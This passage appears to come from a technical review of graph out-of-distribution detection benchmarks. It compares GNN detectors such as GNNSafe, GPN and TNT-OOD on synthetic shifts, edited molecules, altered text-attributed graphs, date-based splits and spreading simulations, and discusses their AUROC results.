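| GPN | 61.1 | 91.6 | 62.4 | 90.8 |

On neutral graphs, GPN flags only 8.4% of OOD nodes at a threshold that flags about 5% of ID nodes. Poor classification doesn't explain this weak detection. On homophilic graphs, the classifier used to compute the energy, MSP and GNNSafe scores labels 98.4% of ID nodes correctly, yet MSP, the best of the three scores, has an AUROC of only 61.0%.

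A much simpler score does better. Cai and colleagues fit a normal distribution to the features of each of the three classes, with a shared covariance, and score each node by how improbable its features are. This density score ignores links and needs no neural network. Its AUROC on new classes is about 80% at every level of homophily.

### Why the density score wins

A calculation gives nearly the same figure. In units of the noise, an ID node's squared distance from its class centre averages 16, one for each feature, with a standard deviation of 5.7. A new class lies 3 units from the nearest known centre, so its nodes average 16 + 3² = 25, with a standard deviation of 8.2. The AUROC is then about Φ(9 / √(5.7² + 8.2²)) = Φ(0.9), or 82%.

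The eight detectors probably lose this information in two ways. The 60° turn reduces a node's component along the known class direction from 3 to 1.5 and adds a component of 2.6 along the unused direction. A classifier may discard the unused direction because it doesn't help separate the known classes. The drop from 3 to 1.5 affects the logits, but a plain average over a node and its 12 neighbours gives the node's own features a weight of only 1/13.

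The feature shift is hard to detect even with full knowledge of the generator. The best possible score based on a node's features compares their probability before and after the 45° turn, and its AUROC is only about 73%. Results near 50% are still poor, but they are about 23 points below that limit, rather than 50 points below a perfect score that no such method could reach.

For the structural shift, Cai and colleagues also tried a simple score that flags nodes whose features agree unusually well or badly with their neighbours' features, but it too stayed near chance. This is probably because sharing a class adds 9 to the measure of agreement between two nodes, while sharing a role adds only 1. The rewiring also affects ID nodes, since about half of their links lead to OOD nodes and follow the same rule. The result therefore doesn't rule out detecting this shift with simple statistics.

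### How far the synthetic results carry

The density score's lead would probably shrink on a real citation graph. The score assumes that each class follows a normal distribution and that all classes share a covariance, which is nearly how these data were generated. It also has to estimate only 136 variances and covariances for the 16 features here, compared with more than 4 million for CoraML's 2,879 words. Stadler and colleagues' CoraML test has about 82 labeled papers from which to estimate them.

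Placing OOD nodes at random also removes the clustering that GNNSafe and GPN are designed to use. On neutral graphs, averaging lowers the energy score's AUROC by 2.4 points. It could raise the AUROC when the OOD nodes are papers from a new field that cite each other.

Users may also disagree about whether a detector should flag the feature shift. Someone monitoring data quality would want the detector to flag it. Someone looking for new classes would want the detector to ignore it, because the shift leaves the correct class unchanged, and for that user an AUROC of 50% is the right result. The new-class result is harder to justify, because the density score shows that each node's own features contain enough information to do much better.

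### Molecules with the same number of atoms

Whole-graph detectors also miss changes that simple statistics detect. In addition to studying checkpoint selection, Lu and Yan tested whether 12 detectors respond to structure when graph size doesn't distinguish in-distribution from out-of-distribution graphs. In ordinary benchmarks it often does, as in the AIDS dataset.

One of their tests uses graphs generated by attaching small patterns of nodes, called motifs, to a tree. The anomalous graphs contain motifs that never occur in training, or the usual motifs in unusual proportions. The distribution of graph sizes stays the same. The other test edits real molecules by moving rings or replacing six-atom rings with smaller rings and short chains. In the main versions, each molecule keeps the same number of atoms and bonds and the same types of atom.

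To check that the changes are detectable, Lu and Yan use baselines that count small connected subgraphs in each graph and measure how far the counts are from those of the normal training graphs. The baselines have no neural network and no settings tuned for each dataset. Most of the 12 detectors missed many of the structural changes that the baselines detected.

Decalin and bicyclopentyl show how this can happen. Decalin has two six-atom carbon rings that share a bond, and bicyclopentyl has two five-atom carbon rings joined by a bond. Both have 10 carbon atoms and 11 bonds between carbons. In both, two carbons have three carbon neighbours and eight have two, and the neighbours also match, so every round of message passing produces the same set of atom representations. A standard GNN that receives only atoms and bonds therefore gives both molecules the same score, however long it trains, although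 counting five-atom rings would distinguish them.

This limitation can't explain every miss, because many edits also change how many neighbours some atoms have. For example, turning a six-atom ring into a five-atom ring with a one-atom tail creates one atom with three neighbours and one with a single neighbour.

Lu and Yan ran pilot tests on four detectors and fixed their criteria before the other eight produced any structural results, so they didn't adjust the criteria to suit the outcome. The comparison still favours the counts somewhat, because Lu and Yan knew what kind of structure they would alter, whereas a chemist has to choose the counts before knowing how an unusual molecule will differ. But the counts take little compute, and including them in the same table makes a neural detector's high AUROC more informative.

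### Changing the text or the links of real graphs

*Text Meets Topology* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) applies separate changes to real graphs whose nodes have text. Its benchmark, TextTopoOOD, covers 11 graphs, including citation networks and networks of products bought together. A pretrained text model turns each node's text into 384 numbers. In the tests below, a GNN trains on the original graph, and the nodes of an altered copy count as OOD.

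The table gives AUROC on Cora in percent. TNT-OOD is Wang and colleagues' own detector, which adds to the energy score a measure of how badly a node's text fits its surroundings.

| Change to Cora | Energy | GNNSafe | TNT-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts swapped within a field | 54.2 | 56.7 | 66.7 |
| Texts swapped between fields | 90.5 | 96.2 | 97.1 |
| Words replaced by synonyms | 85.4 | 91.5 | 96.6 |
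| Words replaced by antonyms | 82.7 | 89.0 | 95.8 |
| Links rewired, mild | 74.0 | 81.5 | 79.1 |
| Links rewired, strong | 84.2 | 97.0 | 97.4 |

Swapping abstracts between papers tests for a kind of mix-up that random noise doesn't reproduce. The energy score easily detects swaps between fields but is close to chance on swaps within a field. This makes sense for a classifier-based score, since a theory paper with another theory paper's abstract still looks like a theory paper. Someone maintaining the database would want to find both kinds of error.

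The swaps between fields differ from a single clerical error because Wang and colleagues swap every text in the copy. A paper's neighbours therefore have wrong abstracts too, and averaging their features mixes several fields. If only one abstract were wrong, its neighbours would provide much more evidence for the right field. In the other rows too, an altered paper has only altered neighbours, so averaging scores never mixes ID and OOD nodes, which helps GNNSafe.

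The synonym test is meant to preserve a text's meaning, and the antonym test to reverse it. But all three detectors detect the synonym version slightly more easily, so they can't be responding mainly to the change in meaning. Wang and colleagues also introduce a spelling error into every word they replace. Academic words often have synonyms but no antonym, so the synonym version probably contains more replacements and more errors. Testing whether a detector responds to new wording would require a version without spelling errors.

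The strong rewiring replaces every link and makes links between fields more likely than links within a field, which lowers the share of same-field links on Cora from 81% to roughly 10%. GNNSafe then reaches 97.0%, whereas no detector in Cai and colleagues' benchmark beat chance on rewiring that kept the links between classes constant. The two tests differ in other ways, including how many of a node's neighbours are OOD, but they suggest that detectors respond to rewiring mostly when it changes which classes a node's neighbours belong to.

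TextTopoOOD also includes withheld classes that a language model chose for being similar or dissimilar to the retained ones. For Cora and CiteSeer, however, the two labels are swapped between the list of withheld classes and the tables of results, so the results can't show which kind is harder.

### Later papers and other regions

A deployed detector is more likely to encounter gradual change than a graph with every abstract swapped. GNNSafe's original evaluation included two tests of this type, which split arXiv papers by publication date and users of the streaming site Twitch by region.

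Wang and colleagues ran a similar test by date. They trained a subject-area classifier on arXiv papers published up to 2015 and treated papers from three later periods as OOD. Each period's graph contains only citations that existed by the end of that period. The figures are AUROC in percent.

| Detector | 2017–2018 | 2018–2019 | 2019–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 56.6 | 57.2 | 60.4 |
| Energy | 58.7 | 59.3 | 65.1 |
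| NODESAFE | 66.6 | 68.6 | 78.5 |
| TNT-OOD | 65.6 | 66.9 | 76.3 |

All four detectors do best on the latest papers, possibly because the subject matter has moved further from the training data. But the mix of subjects may also have changed, and recent papers have had little time to be cited. An AUROC based only on each paper's number of links would show how much of the result comes from age alone.

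Averaging scores over neighbours helps in this test, where GNNSafe reaches 75.5% in the last period, 10 points more than the energy score. But on the same arXiv graph with mildly rewired links, GNNSafe gets only 9.9%, while the energy score gets 95.6%. Links between ID and OOD papers can't explain GNNSafe's low score, since every paper in the rewired copy counts as OOD.

One possible cause is a difference between the groups unrelated to the rewiring. The public arXiv split puts the newest papers in the test set. If Wang and colleagues used it for the ID group, as their description suggests, that group contains recent papers with few links, while the rewired copy contains papers of every age. The effect of averaging could then come from the number of links instead of the rewiring. Whatever the cause, someone who judged averaging by the artificial test would decide against using it to detect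 a change over time, where it does help.

By contrast, averaging lowered AUROC in Tolloso and Bacciu's date-based arXiv test. Their classifier learned to predict publication periods, whereas Wang and colleagues' predicts subjects, which is closer to what a library would train a classifier to do.

Twitch's regional split also mixes causes. Cai and colleagues point out that features, links and the mix of classes can all change together when a benchmark defines OOD nodes by region or date. Users in another region may write in another language, follow different channels and form denser or looser groups. A high AUROC would show that a detector can recognise the new region, but not which of these differences it used.

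Whether a detector should flag these nodes depends on its purpose. Flagging papers from a changed period is useful for deciding when to retrain, although the classifier may still label many of them correctly. For a librarian looking for new subjects, most of those flags would be false, because most papers from 2018 belong to subjects that already existed in 2015.

### OOD status that spreads along links

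*Spreading Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* models a change that passes from one node to its neighbours, as an infection does. At each step, every infected node infects each healthy neighbour with probability 0.5. A healthy node with two infected neighbours therefore has a 1 − 0.5² = 75% chance of infection. In a second version, infected nodes can also recover.

An infected node counts as OOD and receives new features. The simulation stops when more than 75% of the nodes are infected. The reported AUROC is an average over all steps, because a user wouldn't know how far the infection had spread.

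The paper's own detector, EDBD, favours neighbours with similar energies and also lets a node keep more of its own energy when the energies around it vary widely. The spreading results in the table are for the version without recovery. All figures are AUROC in percent.

| Test | Energy | GNNSafe | EDBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, withheld classes | 91.5 | 92.8 | 93.0 |
| Cora, spreading | 96.4 | 93.5 | 97.5 |
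| LastFM Asia, spreading | 93.6 | 83.7 | 94.1 |
| Simulated COVID-19, one first case | 80.5 | 80.7 | 81.6 |

On Cora, ordinary averaging raises AUROC by 1.4 points over the energy score alone when classes are withheld, but lowers it by 2.9 points when OOD status spreads. On LastFM Asia, a social network of music listeners, the drop is almost 10 points. Averaging mixes the scores of infected and healthy nodes at the boundary of a spreading infection, where they are neighbours. EDBD limits averaging in two ways that recover the loss, and on Cora either limit alone brings AUROC to at least 96.8%.

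The two Cora tests differ in their classifiers as well as in where the OOD nodes are placed. The spreading test scores nodes with a classifier that ignores links, while the withheld-class test uses a GNN. If anything, this should have favoured averaging in the spreading test, because errors in a node's score are less likely to be shared by its neighbours' scores when links aren't used to compute them.

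New features also make the infected papers easy to spot. On Cora, each of the 1,433 words appears in an infected paper with probability 0.1, so it typically has about 143 random words. The energy score reaches 96.4% from these features alone. As with Bernoulli noise, a word count might do nearly as well, and the spread itself adds little to the result.

The COVID-19 test is more demanding, but it is also a simulation. It places generated patients on the LastFM Asia network and specifies which of 23 symptoms, such as cough or loss of smell, each one has. The known classes are healthy people and people with allergies, colds or flu, and COVID-19 is the new class. Colds and flu are infectious too, but the simulation assigns them to people at random, so only COVID-19 patients form clusters. A detector that relied on clusters could therefore mistake a real flu outbreak for a new disease.

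Averaging over all steps also gives the start of an outbreak no extra weight, although early detection would matter most. The first patient has no infected neighbours, just as the first paper in a new field has no neighbours from that field. A score for each step would show how many cases must appear before information from neighbours helps the detector.

### Blind spots and real categories

Controlled changes can reveal a weakness in a detector that withheld classes hide. If a withheld field differs in vocabulary, a detector can get a high AUROC without detecting that the field's citations are also unusual. Lu and Yan's molecules and Cai and colleagues' rewired links remove the easier signal, so the detector has to use the other one. Unlike a fixed set of withheld fields, the tests by date and by spread include OOD nodes that arrive gradually and have mostly familiar neighbours at first.

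A detector that does poorly on separate changes may do well when they occur together. On CiteSeer, TNT-OOD has an AUROC of 71.9% with mild rewiring, 84.2% when Wang and colleagues mix each paper's features half and half with those of other papers, and 94.1% with both changes. A new research field usually brings new words and new citations together, so one-change tests may underestimate how well a detector would detect the new field. But the combination helps only if the detector responds to the separate changes. In Cai and colleagues' benchmark, the combined shift was as hard to detect as either shift alone.

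Withholding a class is also the only one of these tests in which the OOD nodes belong to a real category that people chose to name and distinguish. The new classes in Cai and colleagues' graphs are directions in a 16-dimensional space. Infected papers on Cora contain random words, and papers from a later year mostly belong to known subjects. None of these other tests measures whether a detector can tell neuroscience papers from machine learning papers when both use the word "neuron".

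Hoffmann and colleagues' test on arXiv subjects that appeared over time combines some advantages of both kinds of test. The words and citations are real. New papers from known subjects count as in-distribution, so a detector can't succeed just by recognising recent papers.
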